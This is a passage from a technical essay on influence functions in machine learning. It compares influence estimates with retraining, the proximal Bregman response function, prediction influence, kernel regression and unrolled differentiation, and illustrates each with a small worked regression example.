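Without damping, the PBRF minimizes (θ − 1)² − (1/6)(θ − 2)², which is the average Bregman divergence minus one third of the loss on (1, 2). The minimum is at θ = 0.8, so the weight moves down from 1, as expected, because (1, 2) lies above the line and pulls it upwards. For the linear estimate, the gradient on (1, 2) is −1 and the Hessian is 2, so the predicted change is (1/3)(−1)/2, or −0.17. The estimated weight is therefore 0.83, which is close to the PBRF and far from the retrained weight of 1.4.

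The PBRF moves θ by 0.2, twice as far as removing the point (1, 2) moves it at convergence. The line misses this point by 1 in the partly trained model, where θ is 1.0, but by only 0.5 at convergence, where θ is 1.5, so the point has a larger effect on the partly trained model. Subtracting the effect of extra training from the result of retraining therefore does not give the PBRF.

It comes closer to a third quantity, the result of the same short training run without the point. Suppose gradient descent in very small steps takes θ from 0 to 1.0. If (1, 2) had contributed nothing to those steps, the run would have ended at about 0.84. The two agree well here because the model has only one weight and the run is short, but a deep network may not behave this way.

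### Linearization and solver error

The slope of the PBRF at ε = 0 is the influence formula with the Hessian replaced by the damped Gauss–Newton matrix. The gradient of each Bregman divergence is zero at the current outputs, so its second derivatives with respect to the weights contain only the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs, which the Gauss–Newton matrix measures. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence on a different object, the PBRF, rather than an approximation to the usual influence.

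Using this slope to predict a full removal causes linearization error, which in the example is the difference between 0.83 and 0.8. Solver error arises when conjugate gradients or LiSSA, the stochastic recursion, stops before solving the equations accurately. Bae and colleagues explain that Koh and Liang had found LiSSA more accurate than conjugate gradients because the software used different damping for the two methods and so was solving different problems.

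Bae and colleagues use "error" only for the effects of linearization and the solver. They call the effects of the warm start, damping and unfinished training "gaps", because each separates the exact solutions of two different problems. A better solver or a smaller ε would bring the estimate closer to the PBRF without bringing the PBRF closer to retraining.

The distinction is mathematically sound, but it describes damping too favorably. Researchers add damping because they can't otherwise invert the matrix. The result shows what would happen if something tied the weights to their current values, which few of them set out to learn.

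### How much each step contributes

For each network, Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen training points, one at a time. They continued training each warm-start version for half the original number of epochs and measured the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training set. For logistic regression, all five differences rounded to zero.

The gaps were much larger in deep networks. For ResNet-20, a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the warm start moved the outputs by 5.8, damping by 4.4 and unfinished training by 3.3. Linearization and solver error each contributed less than 0.01. The gaps were largest for a small transformer language model trained for only ten epochs, where unfinished training contributed 61.7, the warm start 57.9, linearization 5.0 and solver error 3.3.

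They also correlated the influence estimates with the actual changes in test loss for five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation first and the rank correlation second.

| Estimates compared with | Multilayer perceptron | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | −0.55 / 0.01 | −0.19 / 0.12 | −0.16 / −0.08 | 0.45 / −0.07 | 0.09 / −0.06 |
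| Warm-start retraining | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.25 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.02 / 0.09 |
| PBRF | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

With 20 removals, two unrelated lists would often have a correlation of 0.2 or −0.2, so most of the differences between cold and warm starts could be chance. The high correlations with the PBRF could not be chance, but even with the PBRF, LeNet's rank correlation was only 0.52, so the estimates put many images in the wrong order.

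Choosing images at random also makes retraining look like a worse match for the estimates than it did in earlier tests. Those tests mostly removed the most influential images, whose effects stood out more from the noise of retraining.

Another experiment by Bae and colleagues gives better evidence that extra training distorts the comparison. They continued training a perceptron twice, once with all the data and once without the chosen point, and compared the results. On four data sets, the influence estimates had Pearson correlations of 0.52 to 0.92 with the difference between the two runs, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for an ordinary warm start. Both runs minimize the original training loss, so the improvement does not depend on accepting the PBRF as the target.

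The gaps and errors also depended on the settings. In a perceptron trained on a tenth of MNIST, longer training reduced the gap from unfinished training, greater width reduced linearization error, and weight decay reduced the overall mismatch. Depth had no strong effect on any component of the mismatch, contrary to what Basu and colleagues had reported. Removing a larger share of the data sharply increased linearization error. More damping reduced linearization and solver error but widened the gap that damping causes.

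A close match with the PBRF can't establish that the estimates are useful, because stronger damping improves the match while moving both quantities further from what retraining would give. With very strong damping, the PBRF barely moves from the trained weights, and the influence formula predicts that small movement almost perfectly.

### Conflicting results on the warm start

Bae and colleagues found that the warm start was one of the largest sources of mismatch. This conflicts with Basu and colleagues' finding that warm and cold starts gave similar weights and similar correlations with the influence estimates.

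The similar correlations are weak evidence that the retrained networks behaved alike. For ResNet-20 in the table above, the Pearson correlation was near zero for both kinds of retraining, but the two kinds may still have disagreed with each other. A small distance between weights doesn't guarantee similar predictions either. Bae and colleagues compared the outputs directly on many more kinds of task, so their evidence that the starting point matters is stronger.

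Their measure has its own weakness. For LeNet on MNIST, the outputs from cold and warm starts differed by 7.4 after they removed one of about 6,000 images. A single random image is unlikely to matter that much. Most of the difference probably comes from the two training runs settling on different solutions, which could happen even with identical data. The cold start used the same initial weights and initially the same order of examples, but small differences can still grow.

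Weight decay may explain part of the conflict, because it favors small weights and so narrows the choice between otherwise equal solutions. Basu and colleagues used it in many of their experiments, while Bae and colleagues trained their perceptrons without it. A warm start may therefore be a fair substitute for a cold one in small networks with enough weight decay, but the results don't justify assuming this for large networks.

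### Unlearning a point and never having seen it

In the Alignment Forum post *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out*, Fabien Roger (2023) accepted the PBRF as a description of the estimates and asked how the estimates could be useful. He suggested using them to form hypotheses about how changes to the data would affect a model's behavior, because he saw no strong evidence that they could reliably predict those effects.

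A reader of the LessWrong copy of the post stated the main objection to the PBRF, which is that a network that learns to fit a point and later learns to fit it badly is not equivalent to one that never learned from the point. The post draws on conversations with Roger Grosse, a co-author of the 2022 paper, but it doesn't report his view on this objection, only his view that the exact strength of the damping makes little difference. That view is more plausible for the ranking of training points than for the size of their effects, because damping sets the size in directions where the loss is flat.

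The model with two inputs shows how serious the objection can be. After training, it fits the point with input (0, 1) exactly, so the gradient of the loss on that point is zero, and so is the influence estimate. With any damping, the PBRF leaves b at 1. A model trained without the point would predict 0 for that input, so the prediction is due entirely to the point, even though both the estimate and the PBRF assign it no influence.

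More generally, when ε = 1/n, the loss on z cancels the Bregman term for z except for a constant push on the output at z. Its strength depends on how badly the network currently fits z. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so the push in a real classifier would be small but not zero. Still, the PBRF can seriously understate the importance of points that a network has memorized.

Grosse and his co-authors acknowledge a related limitation in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They expect influence functions to miss nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits (groups of weights that together carry out a computation). They tested their estimates against the PBRF but did not examine how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they wanted to understand. In a talk later in 2023, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*,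 Grosse called the PBRF "a particular notion of ground truth".

Grosse also described how influence estimates had suggested that a language model learns almost nothing about "A is B" from text that states the relation in the reverse order. Other researchers had since confirmed this prediction by fine-tuning GPT-3 on such statements. This is evidence for the method, but the experiments added data to a trained model, which is much closer to the PBRF than to training without the data from the start.

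### Which uses need which question

Bae and colleagues defend the PBRF by arguing that the usual applications, such as finding mislabeled data, don't require exact retraining. They gave random labels to 10% of the images in a small MNIST training set and ranked all the images by each one's effect on its own loss. The top 20% of the list contained over 80% of the corrupted images, whether they ranked by the PBRF or by influence estimates.

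This supports the defense for that application, since the goal is to find wrong labels, not to predict a retrained model. But they compared the rankings only with random inspection, whereas Koh and Liang had also compared theirs with training loss for spam. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much either method improves on checking the images with the highest training loss.

The PBRF is clearly the wrong target when data must be deleted on request. *When unlearning is free* (2025) defines the goal of unlearning as a model that behaves as if it had never seen the deleted data. Ideally, it would be statistically indistinguishable from a model trained without those data from a random start. In the model with two inputs, leaving b at 1 would preserve the deleted label perfectly. Choosing data for a new model raises the same question, because that model will also be trained from scratch.

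Some methods nevertheless use unlearning in place of retraining because it takes less compute. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) proposes measuring a data set's influence by unlearning it from a trained model instead of training another model without it. The reader's objection applies here too, so a user would need to check the results against retraining before relying on them as a substitute.

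For someone who wants to adjust an existing model, the local question may be the right one. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, argue that influence functions can predict only the first steps of fine-tuning on a slightly changed loss. They criticize Bae and colleagues for relying on convexity and give a derivation that doesn't require it. Their derivation holds the leftover gradient of an unfinished run constant as the weight on z changes. In the three-point example stopped at θ = 1.0, this condition also gives 0.8.

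The criticism applies only partly to the PBRF, because the damped Gauss–Newton matrix is positive definite as long as the loss is convex in the network's outputs, even if the training loss is not convex in the weights. The more serious problem is that retraining may not reach a nearby solution even if one exists. Schioppa and colleagues proved that the distance between two runs with slightly different losses can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and they observed this growth in their experiments.

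They tested the consequences by slightly lowering the weight of one training point at a time and continuing to train, with the same order of examples in every run. After a few steps, the influence estimates predicted the changes in test loss well for BERT, a language model trained to classify sentiment, but the correlation then fell quickly to around zero. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was lower from the start and also declined. The PBRF avoids this drift because it holds the predictions and weights near their starting values, so an estimate's agreement with the PBRF is little evidence that it predicts the result of a long retraining run.

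Schioppa and colleagues then used the estimates to correct a wrong prediction, a task that needs only a few steps. They found the 50 training examples that most supported the prediction, changed their labels to the desired one and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. With BERT, this worked far more often than relabeling random examples from the same class, but with the ResNet the success rate rose by only 2% on average.

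Later researchers have widely adopted the PBRF without agreeing on its purpose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, presents it as a classical remedy for the poor performance of the original formula, and *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to networks that take graphs as input. But *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) reports that there is still no general agreement on how to interpret influence functions in neural networks.

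Bae, who led the 2022 paper, has since returned to retraining as the target. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the connection between influence functions and retraining "tenuous" in neural networks. They add that influence functions can't account for when a training point appeared or for several stages of training. They want to predict the effect of changing the data, so they test attribution methods by removing groups of points and averaging over repeated training runs.

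## The prediction as a function of the data distribution

Koh and Liang's formula computes a training point's influence on a test loss from its influence on the weights. Hampel's definition doesn't need this step, because it applies to any number that depends on the data, including a trained model's output at a fixed input x*. The influence function of that output is the prediction influence, the rate at which the output changes as a training point z is upweighted, regardless of how the model's weights change.

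### The derivative without the weights

In the three-point example, the best slope is the average of xy divided by the average of x². The prediction at x* is therefore

T(P) = x* · E_P[xy] / E_P[x²],

where E_P stands for the average over the distribution P. For the three training points the averages are 3 and 2. Moving a fraction ε of the mass to the point (1, 2), for which xy = 2 and x² = 1, changes them to 3 − ε and 2 − ε. The prediction becomes

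x*(3 − ε)/(2 − ε),

and its derivative at ε = 0 is 0.25x*. At x* = 4, the prediction influence is 1.0 for (1, 2), −1.0 for (1, 1) and 0 for (2, 3). The calculation uses no gradient and no Hessian. Setting ε to −1/2, which removes (1, 2), even gives the exact refitted prediction of 1.4x*.

Few models have such a convenient expression for T(P). But suppose the training loss has a unique minimum that moves smoothly as P changes. Then T(P) is f(x*, θ̂(P)), and the chain rule gives the prediction influence as

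−∇f(x*, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂),

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. For the line, ∇f is x* and the weight influence of (1, 2) is 0.25, so the two routes agree. Koh and Liang's formula, with the output in place of the test loss, is thus one way to compute the prediction influence. The definition itself doesn't mention weights, so it can still make sense when the Hessian has no inverse.

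Researchers use the phrase "influence on the prediction" in several ways. Koh and Liang ask about predictions but mostly compute the effect on a test loss. In *Optimal Sub-sampling with Influence Functions*, Ting and Brochu (2017) have a section titled "Influence on Predictions", where "predictions" means the vector of outputs at all the training inputs. Alaa and van der Schaar use the difference between the outputs of the full model and a model trained without a given point, which is a finite change rather than a rate. In *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023) describe the influence function as the functional gradient of the predictor with respect to the data distribution. Their description is the closest of these to prediction influence as defined here.

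Ting and Brochu wanted to pick a small sample from a large data set so that a model fitted to the sample would stay close to the one fitted to all the data. Their scheme draws each point with a probability proportional to the size of its influence. In linear regression, the size of a point's influence on the predictions is proportional to |rᵢ|√vᵢ, where rᵢ is the residual and vᵢ the leverage, while the size of its influence on the coefficients is proportional to |rᵢ| times the length of (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ. They report that a good sample for estimating the coefficients can differ substantially from a good sample for making predictions, even with the same model.

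The choice of units is one reason for the difference. If we record the inputs of the three-point example in units a tenth as large, they become 10, 10 and 20, and the slope falls to 0.15. The weight influence of (1, 2) falls from 0.25 to 0.025, but the predictions and their influence functions stay the same. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (Fisher, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that multiplying the weights by an invertible matrix A also multiplies the weight influence by A. The length of a weight influence vector therefore depends partly on how the model is parameterized. Fisher and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring length with the Hessian.

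### When the data don't determine the weights

The slope can also be written as a product of two weights, f(x) = w₁w₂x, which is about the smallest model with two layers. Every pair with w₁w₂ = 1.5 fits the three points equally well. At any of these minima the Hessian is 2uuᵀ, where u = (w₂, w₁) is the gradient of the slope with respect to the two weights. The curvature is zero in the direction (w₁, −w₂), because raising one weight and lowering the other in this proportion leaves the product unchanged to first order. The Hessian therefore has no inverse, so the formula for the influence on the weights is undefined.

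A movement v of the weights keeps the training gradient at zero as we upweight (1, 2) exactly when Hv = 0.5u, which simplifies to u · v = 0.25. At the weights (1, 1.5), one solution holds w₁ fixed and raises w₂ at a rate of 0.25, and another holds w₂ fixed and raises w₁ at about 0.167. There are infinitely many solutions, so the weight influence has no unique value.

But u · v is the rate at which the slope changes, so every solution raises the slope at a rate of 0.25 and the prediction at a rate of 0.25x*. The same holds at (15, 0.1) and at any other pair of weights whose product is 1.5. So the prediction influence is well defined here even though the weight influence isn't.

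In practice, researchers would add damping to make the Hessian invertible. With damping λ, the estimated prediction influence of (1, 2) is

x* · 0.5s/(2s + λ), where s = w₁² + w₂².

With λ = 1 and x* = 4, this gives 0.87 at (1, 1.5) and 0.998 at (15, 0.1). Both networks compute the function 1.5x and have a prediction influence of 1.0. The estimates differ because damping penalizes movement of the weights, and the same change in the function takes a different amount of movement in each network. At (15, 0.1), a small change in w₂ changes the slope a lot, so the penalty has almost no effect.

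Less damping reduces the discrepancy. With λ = 0.01, the estimate at (1, 1.5) rises to 0.998. But in a large network some directions have curvatures far below any practical value of λ, and in those directions the way the network encodes its function can affect the estimate considerably. So a difference in influence scores between two networks isn't enough to show that their predictions depend on the data differently.

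The prediction influence can also fail to exist. If the only training input for the earlier model f(x) = ax₁ + bx₂ is (1, 0), any value of b fits equally well. The prediction at (0, 1), which is b, then has no influence function, although the prediction at (1, 0), which is a, still has one.

So a singular Hessian is harmless only if all the equally good weights give the same output at x*, and still do when P shifts slightly. This is always true in the product example, but often not in a large network. When it isn't, the prediction also depends on something other than the loss, such as a penalty, the initial weights or the path that training takes. The definition of T(P) has to include this factor, because otherwise T(P) isn't a well-defined function and can't be differentiated.

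### The output and the loss

The test loss depends on the weights only through the output, so by the chain rule, the influence on the loss is the influence on the prediction multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For half the squared error, that derivative is f(x*) − y*, the prediction minus the test label. At the test point (4, 7), it is 6 − 7 = −1, so the training point (1, 2), which has an influence of 1.0 on the prediction, has an influence of −1.0 on the loss.

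The model predicts the test point (4, 6) exactly, so the loss influence of (1, 2) there is zero, but its prediction influence is still 1.0. Removing (1, 2) would raise the loss by 0.08, a second-order effect that the loss influence leaves out.

A loss influence of zero can therefore mean that a training point has no effect on the prediction, or only that the prediction matches the label. Classifiers have a milder version of this problem. If a two-class classifier gives the correct label a probability of 99%, the loss changes with the logit at a rate of only 0.01 in size, so every training point gets a small loss influence, even if the prediction depends heavily on it.

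For a model with a single output, the rate at which the loss changes with the output is the same for every training point. If that rate isn't zero, the influence on the loss and the influence on the prediction rank the points in the same order or in exactly the opposite order. With several outputs, the rankings can differ. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, class A 0.3 and class B 0.2. A training point that raises the score of A at a rate of 2 and lowers the score of B at a rate of 3 has a loss influence of 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 × 3, which is zero. But it moves probability from B to A, so someone who wants to know why the model gives A a probability of 0.3 would want to find it.

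The loss also requires a label, which is often not yet known when a model is in use. The influence on the prediction can be computed for an input without its label.

### Shifts towards another distribution

Many questions about training data concern more than one point, such as what would happen if the data contained more patients from one hospital. To describe such a change, let Q be the distribution of the data to add, and replace P by (1 − ε)P + εQ. Hines, Dukes and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying statistical learning based on efficient influence functions*, show that for a smooth enough functional the derivative is

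d/dε T((1 − ε)P + εQ) = E_Q[IF(z)], taken at ε = 0,

the average of the influence function over Q. The mass that leaves P doesn't contribute because the influence function averages to zero over P.

For the line, the influence of any point (x, y) on the prediction at x* = 4 is 2x(y − 1.5x). If Q puts half its mass on (1, 2) and half on (2, 3), the average influence is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the estimated change in the prediction is 0.05 and the true change is 0.049. With ε = 1, which replaces the data distribution with Q, the estimated change is 0.5 and the true change is 0.4.

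Q can also contain points that are not in the training data. Suppose it consists of the same three inputs with every label one unit higher: (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 4). Their influences on the prediction at 4 are 1, 3 and 4, which average 2.67. Refitting on Q raises the prediction from 6 to 8.67, so the estimate is exact even at ε = 1. Because Q has the same distribution of inputs as the training data, the average of x² stays at 2 and the prediction is linear in ε. For least squares, the approximation error comes only from changes in the inputs.

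Removing a group of k points from n is also a shift of this kind, where Q is the distribution of the group and ε = −k/(n − k). The resulting linear approximation differs only in step size from the sums of influences that Koh and colleagues tested on groups.

If Q only reweights existing data, the derivative can also be computed as the average over P of the influence times a score. Nabi (2026), in *Semiparametric Efficiency Theory as Differential Calculus on a Space of Probability Distributions*, uses the score, a function S that gives the relative gain or loss of mass at each point, to represent a direction of change. If Q puts half its mass on (1, 2) and half on (2, 3), the scores are −1 for (1, 1) and 0.5 for each of the other two points. The average is [(−1)(−1) + (1)(0.5) + (0)(0.5)]/3 = 0.5, as before. Since the influence and the score both average to zero over P, this is their covariance.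 A data shift therefore changes the prediction to first order only if its score correlates with the influence function.

Nabi also explains why an influence function is sometimes not unique. Suppose P must be a normal distribution with variance 1. Its mean and median are equal, so any allowed change to P moves both by the same amount. When the mean is zero, the influence function of the mean is z, and the influence function of the median is about 1.25 for positive z and about −1.25 for negative z. Both functions correctly predict how the mean moves within this family. Statisticians call the influence function with the smallest average square the efficient influence function, and here it is z.

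If P can move in any direction, only one function gives the right derivative in all of them. Adding weight to a single training point takes P out of the normal family, so the effect depends on whether we compute the mean or the median. For the same reason, a training point's influence on the prediction depends on the training method, and two methods that make the same prediction could respond differently to added weight on that point.

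### The sample and the population

So far P has been the distribution that puts equal mass on each training point. Statisticians usually care about the population from which someone drew those points. Both versions have an influence function, and for the weights Fisher and colleagues write them side by side:

−Hₙ(θₙ)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θₙ) and −H⋆(θ⋆)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ⋆).

The empirical influence on the left uses the weights and Hessian from n training points, while the population influence on the right uses those that unlimited data would give.

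Suppose the three training points come from a population in which the best slope is 1.4 and the average of x² is 2.5. The population influence of (1, 2) on the prediction at 4 is then 4 × (2 − 1.4)/2.5 = 0.96, close to the empirical value of 1.0. For (2, 3) it is 4 × 2 × (3 − 2.8)/2.5 = 0.64, while the empirical influence is zero because the line fitted to the three points passes through (2, 3).

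We need only the empirical influence to find the training points that influenced a particular model's output. To judge how much a prediction would vary between samples, we need the population influence, which the empirical influence estimates.

Fisher and colleagues prove that, once n is large enough, the squared gap between the two versions of the weight influence is bounded by a quantity proportional to p⋆²/(μ⋆n), apart from logarithmic factors. μ⋆ is the lowest curvature of the population loss, and p⋆ is an effective number of weights, which can be much smaller or larger than the actual number. Quadrupling the data therefore roughly halves the bound on the gap, while a direction in which the population loss is nearly flat makes the bound much larger. The proof assumes that the loss is convex with a unique minimum and that its curvature doesn't change too quickly. Logistic regression satisfies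 these conditions when the inputs are bounded and the population Hessian is invertible, but deep networks generally don't.

Agrawal, Witty and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Efficient Estimation using Monte Carlo Efficient Influence Functions*, warn against confusing their work with Koh and Liang's. Koh and Liang perturb individual training points, whereas Agrawal and colleagues perturb an estimated distribution to correct errors in a statistical estimate. They start from a probability model of the data and multiply the gradient of the target quantity, the inverse of the Fisher information matrix and the gradient of the log-probability of z. They estimate the Fisher information, which is the average outer product of that last gradient with itself, from data simulated by the model.

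The two calculations can still give the same result. If the three-point model assumes normally distributed errors with a variance of 1, the gradient of the log-probability of (1, 2) is 0.5. If the simulated inputs also have an average x² of 2, the Fisher information is 2 and the result is again 0.25x*. When the model describes the data badly, the matrix computed from simulated data can differ from the Hessian computed from the training data, which can make the two results differ.

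### A standard error for the prediction

Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife gives a standard error for a prediction in the same way as for a mean. Write Pₙ for the distribution of the n training points and P for the population. The von Mises expansion gives

T(Pₙ) − T(P) ≈ (1/n) Σ IF(zᵢ),

where IF is the population influence. If the training points are independent, the terms of the sum are independent too, and each has a mean of zero. The variance of the prediction is then approximately the average of IF² divided by n. Replacing the population influence by the empirical one gives Jaeckel's estimate, the sum of the squared influences divided by n².

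At x* = 4 the three influences are −1, 1 and 0, so the infinitesimal jackknife gives an estimated variance of 2/9 and a standard error of 0.47 from a single fit. The ordinary jackknife, which refits the line without each point in turn, gives predictions of 6.4, 5.6 and 6.0 and a standard error of 0.46.

The close agreement doesn't show that 0.47 is correct, since the textbook formula for regression, which assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere, gives 0.82. The jackknife methods use the residual at each input, and the point with the most leverage, (2, 3), happens to have a residual of zero. Three points are too few to settle which method is better, and the theory behind the infinitesimal jackknife holds only for large n.

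This standard error measures how much the prediction would vary across new training sets. A new label at x* would vary more because it has its own noise. Alaa and van der Schaar construct an interval meant to cover the new label. For each training point, they take the prediction at x* from a model trained without that point, then add and subtract that model's error on the missing point. In the three-point example, this gives 6.4 ± 0.6, 5.6 ± 0.6 and 6.0 ± 0, which span 5.0 to 7.0. The ends of their interval are quantiles of these values. They use influence functions on the weights to avoid retraining n times, and found that an approximation with second-order terms was accurate enough in practice.

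Huang and colleagues separate this data variability, which comes from the choice of training set, from procedural variability, which comes from the initial weights and the order of the examples. The sum of squared influences estimates only data variability, so it can make the prediction of a single network trained from random initial weights look much more certain than it is.

### Kernel regression and derivatives of functions

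Kernel regression makes it possible to differentiate a prediction without using weights at all. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. The method searches a space of functions built from the kernel for the g that minimizes

E_P[(y − g(x))²] + λ‖g‖²,

where ‖g‖ is a measure of size that, for many kernels, is larger for rougher functions. For any positive λ there is exactly one minimum. The functional T now turns a distribution into a whole function, so its derivative is also a function. The value of that function at x* is the prediction influence at x*.

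The derivation follows the same steps as for the weights. At the minimum, λg equals the average over P of (y − g(x)) k(x, ·), where k(x, ·) is the kernel as a function of its second input. Differentiating this condition as P moves towards z = (x_z, y_z) gives

(C + λ) ġ = (y_z − g(x_z)) k(x_z, ·) − λg,

where ġ is the influence function we want. The operator C turns a function h into the average over P of h(x) k(x, ·). It plays the part of the Hessian, but it acts on functions instead of weights. Its eigenvalues are never negative, so C + λ always has an inverse.

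The right-hand side contains the residual at z, as in ordinary regression, and a term −λg that is the same for every training point. The second term arises because the existing points lose mass while the penalty's weight stays the same. Koh and Liang's formula also contains this term because they include the penalty in each point's loss.

With the kernel k(x, x′) = xx′, the method fits a line through the origin with a penalty on its slope. For λ = 0.5, the slope in the three-point example falls from 1.5 to 1.2. The influences on the prediction at x* = 4 are −1.28 for (1, 1), 0.32 for (1, 2) and 0.96 for (2, 3). The point (2, 3) now has considerable influence because the penalized line passes below it.

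Huang and colleagues build on earlier work by statisticians to write the influence function for squared error in closed form, using only the kernel values between pairs of points. They also prove that the resulting infinitesimal jackknife estimate approaches the true variance as n grows. (Two of the intervals in their appendix divide the estimated standard deviation by n, but the divisor should be √n, as in the main theorem.)

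Kernel regression can describe neural networks through the neural tangent kernel, which is the inner product of the output's gradients at two inputs, ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′). In an extremely wide network, these gradients hardly change during training. If training also penalizes the squared distance from the initial weights, the trained network is the initial function plus a kernel regression on the differences between the training targets and the initial function's outputs.

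For the model f(x) = w₁w₂x, the gradient of f(x) with respect to the weights is (w₂x, w₁x), so the kernel is (w₁² + w₂²)xx′. That is 3.25xx′ at the weights (1, 1.5) and about 225xx′ at (15, 0.1). Damping the weights acts as a penalty on the function, and for the same λ the penalty is weaker when the kernel is larger. This is why the damped estimate is 0.87 at the first weights and 0.998 at the second.

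The initial function still varies from run to run. To remove its effect, Huang and colleagues train a second network from the same initial weights, with each label replaced by the average output of untrained networks at that input. They use this second network to measure how far the particular initial weights shifted the first network's predictions, then subtract that shift. In simulated data with two input features and 1,024 training points, the correction reduced a single network's mean squared error from 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.9 × 10⁻⁵. Averaging five networks gave 1.7 × 10⁻⁵.

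The closed form of the influence function requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every training point, and Huang and colleagues advise against using it on large data sets. In their main experiments, they instead built confidence intervals by retraining on batches or resamples of the data. The good coverage of those intervals supports the kernel description of wide networks but doesn't directly test the influence formula. Most practical networks are also narrower, and their gradients change during training.

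### The true average at a single input

All of these influence functions describe the prediction of a particular method. A statistician may instead want the true conditional mean at x*, which is the average label among all cases whose input is exactly x*, without assuming that the mean is a linear or other smooth function of the input.

If the inputs can take only a few values, the mean label at an input x* has an influence function. For a point with input x*, the influence is its label minus that mean, all divided by p, the probability of x*. Points with other inputs have an influence of zero. *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning*, a 2022 review, uses this discrete case to show how to derive an influence function.

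In the three-point example, the mean label at x = 1 is 1.5 and p is 2/3, so the influence of (1, 2) is 0.5/(2/3) = 0.75. The same point's influence on the fitted line's prediction at x = 1 is only 0.25, because the line also has to fit (2, 3), which limits how far it can move.

With continuous inputs, the probability p of any exact value x* is zero, so we can't divide by p. The average squared influence, which is the label variance at x* divided by p, grows without limit as p approaches zero. When p is zero, the derivative that defines the influence doesn't exist either, because adding any mass at a point (x*, y) makes it the only point with positive mass at x*, and the conditional mean immediately jumps to y.

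Smoother changes to P don't solve the problem. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we raise the labels by one unit for all inputs within 0.001 of x*. This affects 0.2% of the population but moves the conditional mean at x* by one unit. If we narrow the interval, the change affects fewer cases but still moves the mean by one unit. No influence function with a finite variance can represent a quantity that responds this way.

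*Estimating Structural Target Functions using Machine Learning and Influence Functions* (2020) states that, in general, functions of continuous inputs have no influence function. Luedtke and Chung (2023), in *One-Step Estimation of Differentiable Hilbert-Valued Parameters*, note that the value of such a function at a single point usually lacks the derivative that an influence function requires, except in trivial cases such as discrete data. Both statements apply to models that don't restrict the function's shape. If the true mean must lie on a line through the origin, every case helps determine the slope, and the mean at x* has an ordinary influence function.

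*Conditional Influence Functions* (2024) takes the derivative with respect to the conditional distribution of the data given some function of the covariates, rather than the whole distribution P. For the mean label at x*, the influence of a case at x* is then its label minus the mean. This describes how the mean responds when the cases at x* change. It omits the division by p, which reflects how rarely such cases occur, so it can't be used on its own to compute an ordinary standard error for an estimate at x*.

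Another solution is to regularize by replacing the conditional mean with a smoother quantity. The simplest choice is the average label in a small window around x*. If the window contains 10% of the population, a case inside it has an influence of ten times its label's deviation from the window's average. Narrowing the window brings this average closer to the mean at x* but increases the variance. Luedtke and Chung explain that researchers therefore have to narrow the window as the sample grows, and the error usually shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

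Their own method estimates the whole function, written as a sum of basic patterns like the waves in a Fourier series. Even when the function as a whole responds smoothly to changes in P, the influences on its infinitely many patterns may not add up to a finite total. They therefore multiply the influence on each pattern by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen so that the squares of the factors have a finite sum, which gives a regularized influence function that always exists. They choose the factors by cross-validation, testing candidates on held-out data, because larger factors reduce the bias but increase the variance.

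The penalty in kernel regression works in a similar way. With unlimited data, the fitted function is the true conditional mean with each pattern multiplied by μ/(μ + λ), where μ is the eigenvalue of C for that pattern. Fine patterns typically have small eigenvalues, so they shrink the most. The influence function describes this shrunken function, so a confidence interval based on it is for the shrunken function rather than the true conditional mean.

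Huang and colleagues argue that a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function, so an interval for its limiting prediction is also approximately an interval for the true mean. But in their theory λ stays above a fixed positive value as the data grow, and extra width alone doesn't remove the penalty's bias. In the three-point example with λ = 0.5, the prediction at x* = 4 is 4.8 instead of 6. With a million points in the same proportions, the standard error would be tiny, but the prediction would still be 4.8.

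## Differentiating through the training run

When several sets of model weights fit the data equally well, a prediction also depends on where training starts and the path it takes. One way to account for this is to treat the whole training procedure as a function of the weights on the training examples, with the initial model weights, the order of the data, the optimizer and the number of steps held fixed. The derivative of the final model's output with respect to one example's weight is then the prediction influence for that run. Computing it is called unrolled differentiation because it treats training as a long chain of small updates and differentiates each one.

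### Carrying the derivative forward

Gradient descent repeats the update θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇R(θₜ), where η is the learning rate. Adding ε L(z, θ) to the training loss adds −ηε∇L(z, θₜ) to every update. Write rₜ for the rate at which θₜ changes with ε, at ε = 0. Differentiating the update gives

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) rₜ − η∇L(z, θₜ),

where Hₜ is the Hessian at θₜ. The initial weights don't depend on the data, so r₀ = 0. The first term carries forward the effect of earlier updates, and the second adds the direct effect of z on the current one. If training uses small batches, Hₜ is the Hessian of the current batch, and the second term appears only when the batch contains z.

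In the three-point example, suppose gradient descent starts from θ = 0 with η = 0.25. The gradient of the loss on (1, 2) is −2 at the start, so the point's influence on θ after one step is 0.25 × 2 = 0.50. The next update multiplies this influence by 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which gives 0.25, and adds 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.31. The total is 0.56. The table gives the influence of each training point on θ.

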